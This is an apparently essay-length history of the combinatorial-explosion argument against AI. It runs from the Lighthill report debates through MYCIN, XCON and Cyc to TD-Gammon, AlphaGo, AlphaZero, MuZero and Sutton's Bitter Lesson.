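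Pruning also fits badly with Lighthill's use of "heuristic". He took it to mean that a program stores and uses a large amount of knowledge from human experience. Alpha-beta pruning contains no chess knowledge, and it always leads to a move as good as the full search would find. The program guesses only at the order in which to try moves, and a bad guess only slows the search. McCarthy's *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* describes one way to improve the order, called the killer heuristic. The program keeps a list of moves that succeeded in parallel positions and tries them first, so this knowledge comes from its own search. McCarthy also corrected Lighthill on the importance of the evaluation function. Experiments had shown that choosing which lines to examine mattered more, because programs usually went wrong by missing a line rather than by misjudging a final position.

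Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, came closer to agreeing with Lighthill. He explained heuristics with everyday rules, such as going to London first to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh. He pointed out that Lighthill had hardly considered whether general principles govern such rules, and named one, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael.

Their theorem, published in 1968, concerns a program that looks for the shortest route through a network. At each stage the program extends the route with the smallest total of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. If the estimates are never too high, the program always finds a shortest route. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination meets this condition, and one formula computes it for every town. Lighthill had written that such a program requires stored human estimates of how near each point is to the goal, which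 is wrong for the road map. Needham did not expect many more principles of this kind, though. He accepted that understanding ordinary text was a prime example of combinatorial explosion and said he basically agreed with Lighthill's conclusions.

### Knowledge that removes the search

The report most directly affected Donald Michie, who had founded the longest-established British research group, at Edinburgh. In his comment in the same volume, he complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but had not asked for their views. He also rejected "building robots" as a name for the basic research. Experimental robots were test equipment, he wrote, much as wind tunnels are for aerodynamics. He hoped for a theory of intelligent systems in general.

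Michie's better answer to the combinatorial explosion appeared in *Nature* in February 1973. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) called the explosion the "natural enemy" of AI researchers and described almost their entire craft as ways of fighting it. He gave three examples of using stored knowledge to fight it.

In the first, a program interprets a line drawing of solid objects with flat surfaces. It has to label each line, for instance as a convex edge, a concave edge or the border of a shadow. Most combinations of labels at a junction could not arise from real objects.

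| Lines meeting at the junction | Combinations of labels | Physically possible |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2,500 | 80 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 70 to 500 |
| 4 | 6 million | 10 to 300 |

Each additional line multiplies the number of combinations by about fifty, but the number of physically possible ones does not keep rising. The program can therefore store the possible combinations and discard nearly all the others.

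The second example, DENDRAL, gives a more mixed result, because some knowledge only slows the growth in the number of candidates, as alpha-beta pruning does, and some stops it. Michie's figures include three sulphur compounds, each with two more carbon atoms than the one before. Their formulas allow 989, 6,045 and 38,322 structures. When DENDRAL applied its chemical knowledge to the mass spectrum, 12, 36 and 153 candidates remained, so the number still grew quickly, but more slowly than the number of possible structures. When it also used the number of methyl groups (small units of one carbon and three hydrogen atoms) from a second kind of measurement, one candidate remained for each of the three compounds, though another compound in the same list still had 21.

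The third example is a puzzle by McCarthy. Someone removes two opposite corner squares from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trial and error soon becomes hopeless, especially on an 80 by 80 board. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. The same short proof works for a square board with any even number of squares on a side.

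As with the toy blocks, a huge number of combinations need not mean a huge search. But these examples don't show that a machine can find the right knowledge for itself. A person noticed the colours of the corners, and Michie acknowledged that no program could yet invent such a representation of a problem.

Michie also knew that wide domains are harder. He compared the Apollo spacecraft's guidance program, which took people to the Moon and back, with a program that could go to the tobacconist and back. The spacecraft's world was regular enough for simple equations to describe, and the programmers had prepared a routine for every probable situation. On the way to the tobacconist, the stairs may be blocked, the front door may be locked, and it may be raining. Even three states for the stairs, three for the door and four for the weather give 36 situations, without counting other people on the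 pavement. Writing a routine by hand for every combination would soon become impractical, so Michie wanted a system that could plan and recover from errors.

He thought translation also needed an enormous amount of knowledge. Winograd had given the example of city councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. Readers use their knowledge of politics to tell that "they" means the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second. Michie concluded that to understand arbitrary texts, a program might need anything their authors knew. This comes close to Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopaedia, and a program would still need a way to find the relevant facts in it.

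### McCarthy's cows on the runway

In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), McCarthy wrote that researchers had recognised the problem of combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. He thought the unsolved problem was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program, and most of his colleagues felt they needed more progress on it before machines could acquire much knowledge automatically.

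McCarthy explained the difference with one of Lighthill's own examples, a British automatic landing system for aircraft that Lighthill had praised as a triumph of conventional engineering. It landed planes better than human pilots, and the authorities had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy replied that radio signals gave the system its exact position and that the airport guaranteed a straight, clear runway. A machine that had to land on an unprepared dirt strip would need to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from a road, and notice any cows, potholes or mud.

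The landing system works in a restricted domain that people maintain for it. It would fail on the dirt strip in the way McCarthy later described in his notes to Schwartz, because it cannot represent a cow.

McCarthy's diagnosis is compatible with Lighthill's, since a program that can represent cows may then face too many possibilities. But if McCarthy is right, a good enough representation should let a program take on new subjects with a moderate amount of computation. If Lighthill is right, the computation required should rise steeply even when the program can express everything it needs. In 1974 nobody had built a system broad enough to test these predictions.

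McCarthy also criticised some of his colleagues' work. He thought much of the field's work suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining which mechanism made it possible. He also complained about researchers who devised a general scheme for intelligent behaviour, such as the General Problem Solver, assumed that any knowledge would fit into it, and published predictions on that basis. He thought one such scheme would probably prove adequate eventually, but wished that inventors would state their hopes more cautiously until then.

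Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had moved to Edinburgh to study the mind, accepted Lighthill's criticism of AI as technology. He wanted AI to provide precise, testable theories of human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for such work. He did not discuss the combinatorial explosion, but he observed that people who read an aunt's handwriting or follow a conversation at a noisy party seem to integrate a wide range of knowledge "in a flash". This counts against any version of the argument that implies nothing could use so much knowledge in time, because brains do. It doesn't follow that the programs of the 1970s could, and Lighthill suspected that the brain owed its abilities to specialised hardware that clever software might never imitate.

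In June 1973 Lighthill debated his findings with Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC televised the discussion.

### The dated judgements

In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990) compared the report with what had happened since. Lam, a former civil servant who had sat on a government research board, judged that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong.

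Lighthill wrote that recognizing handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". In 1990 Lam still found this mainly true. Machines could verify signatures, and Japanese systems could read clearly written characters, but little else had succeeded. But during the 1990s, banks and postal services began using machines that read handwritten amounts and addresses.

Speech recognition is a more direct test, because Lighthill explicitly blamed the combinatorial explosion for its difficulties. He thought a machine could learn to recognise words from more and more speakers only if the vocabulary was exceedingly small, like the ten digits. By 1990 companies were selling systems for spoken numbers and demonstrating prototypes that took measured dictation with about 2,000 words, but Lam knew of none on the market that handled continuous speech. Dictation programs for continuous speech went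 on sale in 1997, and phones now transcribe ordinary talk. Large vocabularies proved manageable partly because English words share a few dozen basic sounds, so a program that has learned the sounds can add a word by storing its pronunciation. Lighthill described the systems he saw correctly but misidentified what limited them.

By 1990 he had already proved too pessimistic about translation. The European Commission was using a system called Systran, which conveyed the meaning of official documents reasonably well, though people had to edit the results. Lam recalled that it had once turned "satellite channel" into the French name for the English Channel. Most of the progress had come from conventional computing and ever larger dictionaries of words in context, and it owed little to what people then recognised as AI.

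Lighthill's remarks on chess mostly described the programs of the time, the best of which played like experienced club players and lost easily to masters. McCarthy had a £250 bet that programs would improve on that by 1978, and he lost it when the chess master David Levy won his match against the leading program that year. By 1987 a program called Hitech had won the Pennsylvania championship against human players, as McCarthy noted in his remarks on Schwartz, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion. Faster search had achieved more than either Lighthill or McCarthy expected. In his review, McCarthy had expected master-level chess to require programs that recognise the patterns behind "chess ideas", in addition to better tree search. Hitech used a lot of chess lore, but it also used more brute force than he considered necessary.

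Lighthill's broadest forecast was correct. He reported a general view among people who had studied the work that it was unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, a highly generalised system that could handle a large knowledge base while learning or organising itself, and nobody built one. His forecast was much more accurate than those in letters he had received from respected scientists, who thought an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale possible in the 1980s or expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000. But a long delay is also consistent with McCarthy's diagnosis and with a shortage of computing power, so the forecast's success does not show what caused the delay.

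### What happened to the money

According to the historical note introducing the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, wrote in 2025 that funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly as a result". Agar says, more cautiously, that people have considered the report a major cause of the slowdown.

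Britain might well have cut its spending on AI without the Lighthill report, though perhaps later or by less. The council was worried about AI before it commissioned the report, partly because Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers. Bushell also describes quarrels at Edinburgh over administration and access to equipment, so serious that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department. In the United States, according to Nigel Shadbolt's *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022), the defence research agency DARPA had substantially cut its AI funding from 1960s levels.

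Lam gives a plausible account of how the report could still have mattered. He had served on a jury and a research board in the same period, and in both groups honest people who did not know what to think were grateful when somebody expressed a strong opinion. He thought the report had swayed decisions in this way, especially among the great majority who had never read it. It became known only as unfavourable to AI, though Lighthill had supported practical automation and computer models of the brain.

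British funding for AI recovered in the early 1980s, which Lam attributes mostly to Japan's ambitious Fifth Generation computer project, which had alarmed other governments. In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. According to Agar, Lighthill wrote to the head of the research council the following month that the changes after his report had greatly helped AI flourish at Edinburgh.

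## Writing the knowledge down by hand: expert systems and Cyc, 1975 to 2025

Lighthill had noticed that programs solved problems only when their builders supplied a lot of human knowledge about the domain, and he considered this a weakness. Researchers at Stanford drew the opposite lesson from DENDRAL, their program for working out chemical structures. They concluded that success depended mainly on knowledge, so they set out to interview experts and write down what the experts knew. They called the resulting programs expert systems, and by 1987 companies and laboratories had built thousands of them. These programs are a convenient test of the argument from combinatorial growth because they are made of rules, which anyone can count.

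### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It had several hundred rules, in roughly this form:

> If the organism is gram-negative, and it is shaped like a rod, and it grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

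The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups. MYCIN works backwards from the question. To identify an organism, it collects the rules whose conclusions concern identity and checks their conditions one at a time. If a condition depends on the organism's shape and the shape is unknown, MYCIN looks for rules that would determine it, and asks the doctor if there are none. The 0.6 is a degree of confidence, where 1 means certainty. If another rule supports *Bacteroides* with 0.5, the program halves the remaining doubt of 0.4, which raises the confidence to 0.8.

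The builders' reasoning was simple and partly improvised. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that expert systems owed their success mainly to specific knowledge and very little to clever reasoning. They wrote that many useful tasks are so narrow that 50 to 1,000 rules make a program competent, and about as many again bring it most of the way to the level of the best experts.

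Like Michie, they pointed to DENDRAL. For the formula C<sub>20</sub>H<sub>43</sub>N, rules about chemical bonds, the mass spectrum and basic chemistry cut 42,867,912 geometrically possible structures to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting a magnetic resonance measurement then left only one. They concluded that each added piece of knowledge helps more than the one before until the program is competent, and that later additions help less because they cover rare cases.

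### Just outside the domain

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy agreed that MYCIN outperformed medical students and practising doctors, as long as its users respected its limits. He then gave the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, for whom MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were over, because cholera causes severe diarrhoea and the recommended treatment doesn't replace the lost fluid.

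MYCIN's concepts include bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. The program asks many questions about a patient but never compares one patient with another, so modifying it to learn from its cases would be hard.

Combinatorial growth does not cause the error in this example. MYCIN produces bad advice as quickly as good advice, and one more rule, about fluids for cholera patients, would correct it. But a program that could infer the need for fluids without that rule would have to represent how an illness and its treatment develop over several days. That would mean revising many of the existing rules, because they cannot represent such a process.

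Lenat and Feigenbaum called this weakness brittleness. An expert system performs well up to the edge of its knowledge and then fails abruptly. A program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. People also get worse outside their specialities, but more gradually, because they can fall back on general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit can apply general knowledge of electronics, try switching the device off and on, or compare the fault with the last time the car broke down.

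Lenat and Feigenbaum reported that joining hundreds of expert systems had not produced a general program, and they blamed the simplifications that make each system efficient. A program that schedules factory machines may treat a milling machine as a single unit with a location and an operator. If someone accidentally drills a hole through its base plate, a person realises that the machine can still hold large parts, while small ones might fall through. The scheduling program doesn't describe the plate in that much detail. Two expert systems that simplify time, or what people believe, in different ways also need extra knowledge to connect them. Lenat and Feigenbaum found that this "glue" gets larger as the systems get broader, though they didn't measure how fast it grows.

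### Counting XCON's rules

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers from a long list, so most orders were unique. Somebody had to add missing parts and decide where everything went in the cabinets. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began writing a program to do this. He called it R1, and Digital later renamed it XCON. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott estimates that configuring a computer typically takes 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. That makes 3<sup>1000</sup> possible sequences, a number with 478 digits.

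XCON hardly searches this space. If it places the components in a suitable order, its rules can determine each step correctly from the current state, and it never has to undo one. McDermott had expected the program to propose arrangements, test them and reject some. In late 1979 six experts checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON eventually configured almost every Digital computer system and saved the company 25 million dollars a year.

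The rule counts come from McDermott, from Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | Coverage or condition |
|---|---:|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Simple orders for one model, the VAX-11/780 |
| September 1979 | about 750 | More complex orders for the same model |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 | Digital's own staff take over maintenance |
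| 1983 or 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States, and some other machines |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

The date of the fourth count is uncertain because Polit gave it as the number "today" in an article that was based on a 1983 talk but appeared in a winter 1985 issue. The date greatly affects which curve fits. A straight line from 1,000 rules in 1981 to 6,200 in 1987 passes through about 2,730 in 1983, close to Polit's figure. An exponential curve between the same endpoints, growing about 36 percent a year, passes through about 2,490 in 1984, which is closer still. A polynomial could fit either date. The published counts are therefore not enough to determine whether the growth was linear, polynomial or exponential.

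The dispute is about how the number of rules grows with the size of the domain, so even a precise curve over time wouldn't settle it. If the number of products had risen by 36 percent a year and each had needed the same number of rules, the number of rules would have grown exponentially over time but only linearly with the number of products.

The 1979 figures allow a better comparison. Between April and September, XCON's database more than quadrupled, from fewer than 100 component descriptions to 420, while its rules tripled, from 250 to 750. The number of possible pairs of components grew much faster than the number of rules, rising at least seventeenfold, from under 5,000 to 87,990. But this is a single interval, and the program was also getting better at the orders it already covered. McDermott was surprised that special situations had required twice as many rules as the basic task.

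He also thought the project had been lucky in its domain. It had almost started with configuring Digital's PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on how to combine them. If it had started there, he wrote, Digital would probably never have adopted the program. The program's early success is therefore weaker evidence about wide domains than its usefulness suggests.

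XCON's worst problem was maintenance. If half of its 6,200 rules change every year, someone has to revise about 3,100 rules a year just to keep the program up to date. Some of this work was needed because Digital kept introducing new options. But Soloway and colleagues also report that XCON, though it still performed satisfactorily, was becoming harder to change, which means the labour per change was rising.

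The way XCON chose between rules may help explain the difficulty. Its programming language checked every rule at every step, and when two rules applied and one covered a more specific situation, it chose the specific one. This made it easy to add an exception without changing the general rule, but anyone who changed a rule had to know which other rules it might displace. If any two of 6,200 rules could interfere, there would be about 19 million pairs to check. Separating the rules into groups would remove most of these pairs, as dividing facts by subject does. McDermott grouped the rules by subtask, but the language did not enforce any organisation. Digital evidently considered the problem expensive but manageable. In response, it developed a new language, RIME, to make the rules easier to maintain, and started rewriting XCON in it.

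### Schwartz and McCarthy on what limits a program

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician at New York University, also criticised MYCIN, but for a different reason from McCarthy's. According to McCarthy's *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz thought combinatorial explosion was the main limit on AI programs. He wanted researchers to extract precise algorithmic problems from the field's confused goals and solve them mathematically. His example was the robotics problem of finding a path around obstacles.

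McCarthy replied that too few of the mechanisms of intelligence correspond to mathematical problems that anyone can solve. Even in chess, he wrote, the improvements had come from people who wrote chess programs, and none had been a conventional mathematical discovery. He complained that Donald Knuth, the leading authority on algorithms, had analysed alpha-beta pruning for moves in random order because this was mathematically convenient, even though chess programs try to examine the best moves first. For robots, McCarthy expected the difficult part to be representing what a robot can and needs to know about physical objects.

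He called this the "epistemological" problem, as opposed to the "heuristic" problem of searching efficiently. The cholera case separates the two, because a computer a thousand times faster would still give the same fatal advice. Schwartz's explanation therefore doesn't fit this case. In chess, where a program can represent every position and legal move exactly, faster search helped produce a world champion ten years after McCarthy wrote his notes.

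Lenat had expected computer time to limit Eurisko, his earlier program, which tried to discover new concepts and heuristics. After it had run for several thousand hours in half a dozen domains, he concluded that the limit had been its lack of ordinary knowledge of the world. This supports McCarthy, though it is Lenat's diagnosis of his own program. Lenat and Feigenbaum still took exponential search seriously. They wrote that more processors divide the time by a constant, while knowledge may reduce the exponent.

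### A program too large to check

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that a complete program for the human mind would be too large and tangled for anyone to verify. To estimate its size, he counted 100,000 words and concepts, 100,000 general facts, 100,000 goals, and 600,000 patterns for perception and movement. He then added more than two million memories of particular events, assuming that a person learns something new every waking minute and forgets nine tenths of it. The total is about three million items, and he considered anything from one to ten million plausible. This agrees with Minsky's earlier estimate of a million. Both estimates come from adding categories, so neither involves a combinatorial explosion.

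Cherniak argued that the combinatorial explosion arises in checking the program. Studies he cited found about one error in every hundred statements, even after proper testing. If each of ten million items took 100 statements, the program would contain a billion statements and, at that rate, ten million errors. He also reported that error rates often rise with program size, apparently because the number of possible transitions between the program's states explodes.

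He contrasted this with a computer disk, whose storage locations are nearly independent, so engineers can test it by sampling them. Beliefs in a mind affect one another, so a single mistake can spread. Even checking a list of beliefs for contradictions can be infeasible. A table of every true-or-false combination for 138 independent statements has about 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup> lines. A machine that started at the Big Bang and checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would still not have finished.

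That calculation covers only the most laborious method. Cherniak thought that people manage with fast procedures that are sometimes wrong. A builder could test a program that uses such procedures by running it on typical cases. Cherniak objected that nobody could specify which cases are typical without specifying human goals and needs, and he asked whether people could rationally rely on such a program as much as on a taxi driver. But people also judge drivers by their past performance, without a complete specification of driving. His doubts were reasonable where mistakes have serious consequences. He noted that in 1985 very few medical diagnosis programs were in regular clinical use, and MYCIN was not among them.

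Cherniak did not claim to have proved such a program impossible, and he left open that a much simpler program, built differently from the human mind, might produce the full range of intelligent behaviour. One of his calculations makes this more plausible. He estimated that the part of human DNA that describes the brain would fill 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages, far less than the program he imagined for an adult mind. If a description that short can produce a brain that learns the rest, a designer may not have to write the full program by hand.

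### The bet on breadth

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought people had to write much of this knowledge by hand, at least to begin with. They wanted a single knowledge base with the common sense that expert systems lacked. Lenat had started building it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and called it Cyc, from "encyclopedia". His team went through encyclopaedia articles one sentence at a time, mostly recording what the writer assumed readers already knew. For example, if an article mentions that people burn coke to turn ore into metal, the reader can infer that the coke and the ore are each worth less than the metal. The team generalised this to the rule that commercial products are worth more than the materials that go into them.

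The 1987 paper predicts that fewer than a million frames, each recording what the program knows about one thing or concept, would significantly improve performance. The authors expected this to take about 200 person-years, 50 million dollars and a decade. For a million frames, that is 5,000 frames per person-year, or about 20 each working day, at 50 dollars per frame. They supported the frame count with three estimates, including their own, which multiplied 30,000 encyclopaedia articles by 30 frames each.

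They identified two opposite effects of the knowledge base's growth on the work of adding an entry. People may take longer to find the entries related to a new one, perhaps in proportion to the logarithm of the base's size, in which case the search takes only twice as long with a million entries as with a thousand. But a larger base is also more likely to contain something similar that people can copy and edit. The authors did not know which effect would be stronger and proposed to find out by building the system.

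More ambitiously, they predicted that knowledge would make learning faster. Once people had entered enough by hand, the program would acquire more by reading, and when it had caught up with human knowledge, it would learn by making discoveries. They expected the hand-entry and reading phases to take about a decade each, after which the system's knowledge would match human knowledge in breadth and depth. They considered the evidence for this timetable only suggestive.

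Search would still be difficult because, as the authors acknowledged, a million entries could allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of entries. They postponed the problem of finding the relevant ones because they expected to understand it better once they had a large system to experiment with. They required only that each part of the knowledge base be coherent by itself, not that the whole be consistent. Cyc's builders later divided it into "microtheories", so that vampires could exist in the context of fiction but not of biology.

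Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, answered a longer version of the paper in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from broad intuitions to detailed engineering proposals without a theory of representation or meaning. They assumed that a machine could hold most of what people know as explicit statements. Smith thought that a statement's meaning depends on how and where someone uses it. "It's getting late", for instance, can mean that a guest should go home or that a farmer should harvest the wheat. If Smith was right, adding more statements would not be enough, however easy they were to add.

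### What became of Cyc

In 1994 the project moved to a company, Cycorp, which Lenat ran until he died in 2023. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc puts the totals after 40 years at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The project therefore used about ten times the labour and four times the money predicted in the 1987 paper.

Cyc did find customers. The Cleveland Clinic used it to help researchers ask questions about heart patients, and American government agencies paid for a knowledge base on terrorism. Another application let schoolchildren practise mathematics by teaching it to a simulated character. But Cyc did not reach the stage at which it could learn most of what it needed by reading, and its abilities did not become as broad as a person's.

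The totals do not suggest that the work needed for each addition grew explosively. Thirty million assertions in 2,000 person-years is 15,000 per person-year, while Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned 5,000 frames per person-year. A frame can contain several assertions, and if the average is three, the two rates are the same. But the 15,000 figure is an average over four decades, and it could hide a rise in the work needed for later entries, particularly if the team imported many assertions from existing databases.

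The number of assertions Cyc needed is a separate question from the cost of each one. At three assertions per frame, the planned million frames would have come to three million assertions, and Cyc passed that number without starting to learn rapidly by itself. The builders may have greatly underestimated how many assertions common sense requires, or the number may have no practical limit. Smith's objection suggests a third explanation, that written assertions were the wrong form for much of this knowledge. Cyc's totals are consistent with all three. To detect a combinatorial explosion, Cycorp would have had to record how many new assertions each additional subject required before the program reached a fixed standard on it, and it published few results on public tests of any kind.

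Search did become a serious difficulty for Cyc. In a 2023 paper on what language models might learn from Cyc, Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus explained that its logical language could express complicated human knowledge, but that general-purpose reasoning in such a language is very slow. Cycorp dealt with this by adding more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, each fast on problems of a particular form. Schwartz's concern therefore applied to Cyc once the program could express much more than MYCIN. The modules reduced the search, but designing them added to the human labour.

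I think this record is stronger evidence against the plan to write common sense by hand than for an explosion in program length.

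## Learned systems in games and on public roads, 1992 to 2026

A program can also acquire knowledge through practice, without anyone writing it down. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM introduced TD-Gammon, a backgammon program in which a small neural network estimated each side's chances of winning from a given position. It played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. After each move it adjusted the network to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one, which took one more move into account. Within a few years TD-Gammon played about as well as the best human players.

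Extending TD-Gammon's method to other games took much longer. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reviews the attempts in chess. NeuroChess, from 1995, used a network with 175 hand-made features of a position as input, but won only 13 percent of its games against GNU Chess, a conventional program. Later programs reached master level, but they added learning to a conventional chess search with many hand-made extensions. Backgammon may have been unusually easy to learn, because the dice push a program into positions it would not have chosen. For some time, TD-Gammon looked like another success that could not be extended beyond its original domain.

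### From chess to Go

Deep Blue's builders took the machine's chess knowledge from people. According to their design slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, they aimed to encode every evaluation term from chess books, add terms for every known weakness of computer players, and leave room for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. The machine had 480 chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second on average.

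Go was the obvious next test. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 turns, which gives roughly 10<sup>123</sup> possible games. Go has about 250 moves per position and 150 turns per game, which gives roughly 10<sup>360</sup>. Even if perfect pruning reduced that to its square root, 10<sup>180</sup> would remain. Go programmers also lacked a good formula for judging a position, so they could not stop the search early and score the position they had reached, as chess programmers did.

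DeepMind's AlphaGo used two neural networks to shorten its search, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A policy network picked out promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position. The program also didn't have to follow each line of play to the end, because a value network estimated who would win.

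People still supplied a lot of the knowledge. The policy network first learned to predict human moves from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games, and got 57 percent of the moves right. The programmers described each position with 48 grids of numbers, including two for "ladders", forced zigzag sequences that every Go player learns to recognise.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. When DeepMind more than quadrupled the hardware, from 428 processors to 1,920 with a similar increase in graphics chips, AlphaGo's rating rose by only 231 points, enough to win about four games in five against the smaller version.

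AlphaGo Zero, the program in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), used no human games. It started with random moves, played about five million games against itself, and then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

### One learning method for three games

AlphaZero extended this method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), describe a cycle of playing and learning:

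1. A single network takes a position and produces two things, a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.
2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows moves that look probable, have led to good results so far, or have had few visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages that value into every move on the path.
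3. The program picks a move, favouring those that the simulations visited most.
4. When the game is over, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the shares of visits and its estimates come closer to the actual result.

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 50 percent and another 10 percent, but out of 800 simulations, 200 visit the first move and 480 visit the second. Training then pushes the two probabilities toward 25 and 60 percent. The next search starts from these better guesses and can find still better moves, which become the new training targets.

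In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. Stockfish used hand-made features such as king safety and pawn structure, along with many special pruning rules, none of which AlphaZero had. AlphaZero's builders gave it the rules, a way of encoding the board and the moves, a typical number of legal moves, and a maximum length for games of chess and shogi.

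The table compares chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play (2026)*, a text on reinforcement learning, gives the number of positions in chess and shogi, and John Tromp calculated the number for Go. A grid is a board-sized array of numbers that describes one aspect of the current position or of one of the seven before it.

| Game | Possible positions | Grids in the description | Training time to overtake a strong program |
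|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chess | 10<sup>47</sup> | 119 | 4 hours |
| Shogi | 10<sup>71</sup> | 362 | 2 hours |
| Go | 10<sup>170</sup> | 17 | 30 hours |

Go has by far the most positions but the shortest description, because its rules are simple. It has 10<sup>123</sup> times as many positions as chess, yet AlphaZero needed less than eight times as long to overtake a strong program. This comparison of training times is rough, since the rival programs were not equally strong. The main part of the network has about 24 million parameters in all three games. So neither program length nor training time grew nearly as much as the number of positions.

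AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in training, whereas a professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. The training took nine hours with 5,000 specialised chips producing games throughout. A single chip would have needed about five years.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019; revised version in *Nature*, 2020) describes MuZero, a program that plans without being given the rules. It learns its own model of each game, which has to predict only the reward, the likely good moves and the final result, and does not have to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also played 57 Atari video games and beat the previous best learning program in 42 of them.

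### What the games kept fixed

These games all have fixed rules and a score that a computer can calculate, and the programs could practise as much as their builders' computing budgets allowed. MuZero's main Atari version used 20 billion frames of each game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to need less practice used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. DeepMind's human tester had typically practised each game for about two hours. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that their method does not directly address poker, in which players can't see each other's cards.

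DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go. If each new game requires another 24 million parameters and its own round of training, program length and practice grow linearly with the number of games. Linear growth is much slower than a combinatorial explosion, but it doesn't show that a system gets better at learning games as it learns more of them. DeepMind did train one network, Gato (2022), on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and controlling robots. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. But it learned mainly by imitating records of other agents, most of which had already mastered one task each.

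Even a small change to a game could matter to a learned system. In Go, White receives extra points as compensation for moving second. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's value network for 7.5 points, and in their tests they used a handicap system that kept the compensation at 7.5. A person told that the compensation is now 5.5 points subtracts two from White's score.

Programs with superhuman skill also had weaknesses within their own domain. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program built on the same principles as AlphaZero. Their program won over 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could beat their program. It led KataGo to form large circular groups of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won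 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo's millions of games of self-play had evidently included too few positions of this kind.

### Where the human work went

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first but later stopped helping and even got in the way, while search and learning kept improving as computation became cheaper. Sutton agreed with the critics that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so he wanted researchers to stop trying to write them down and to build only the methods that can discover them.

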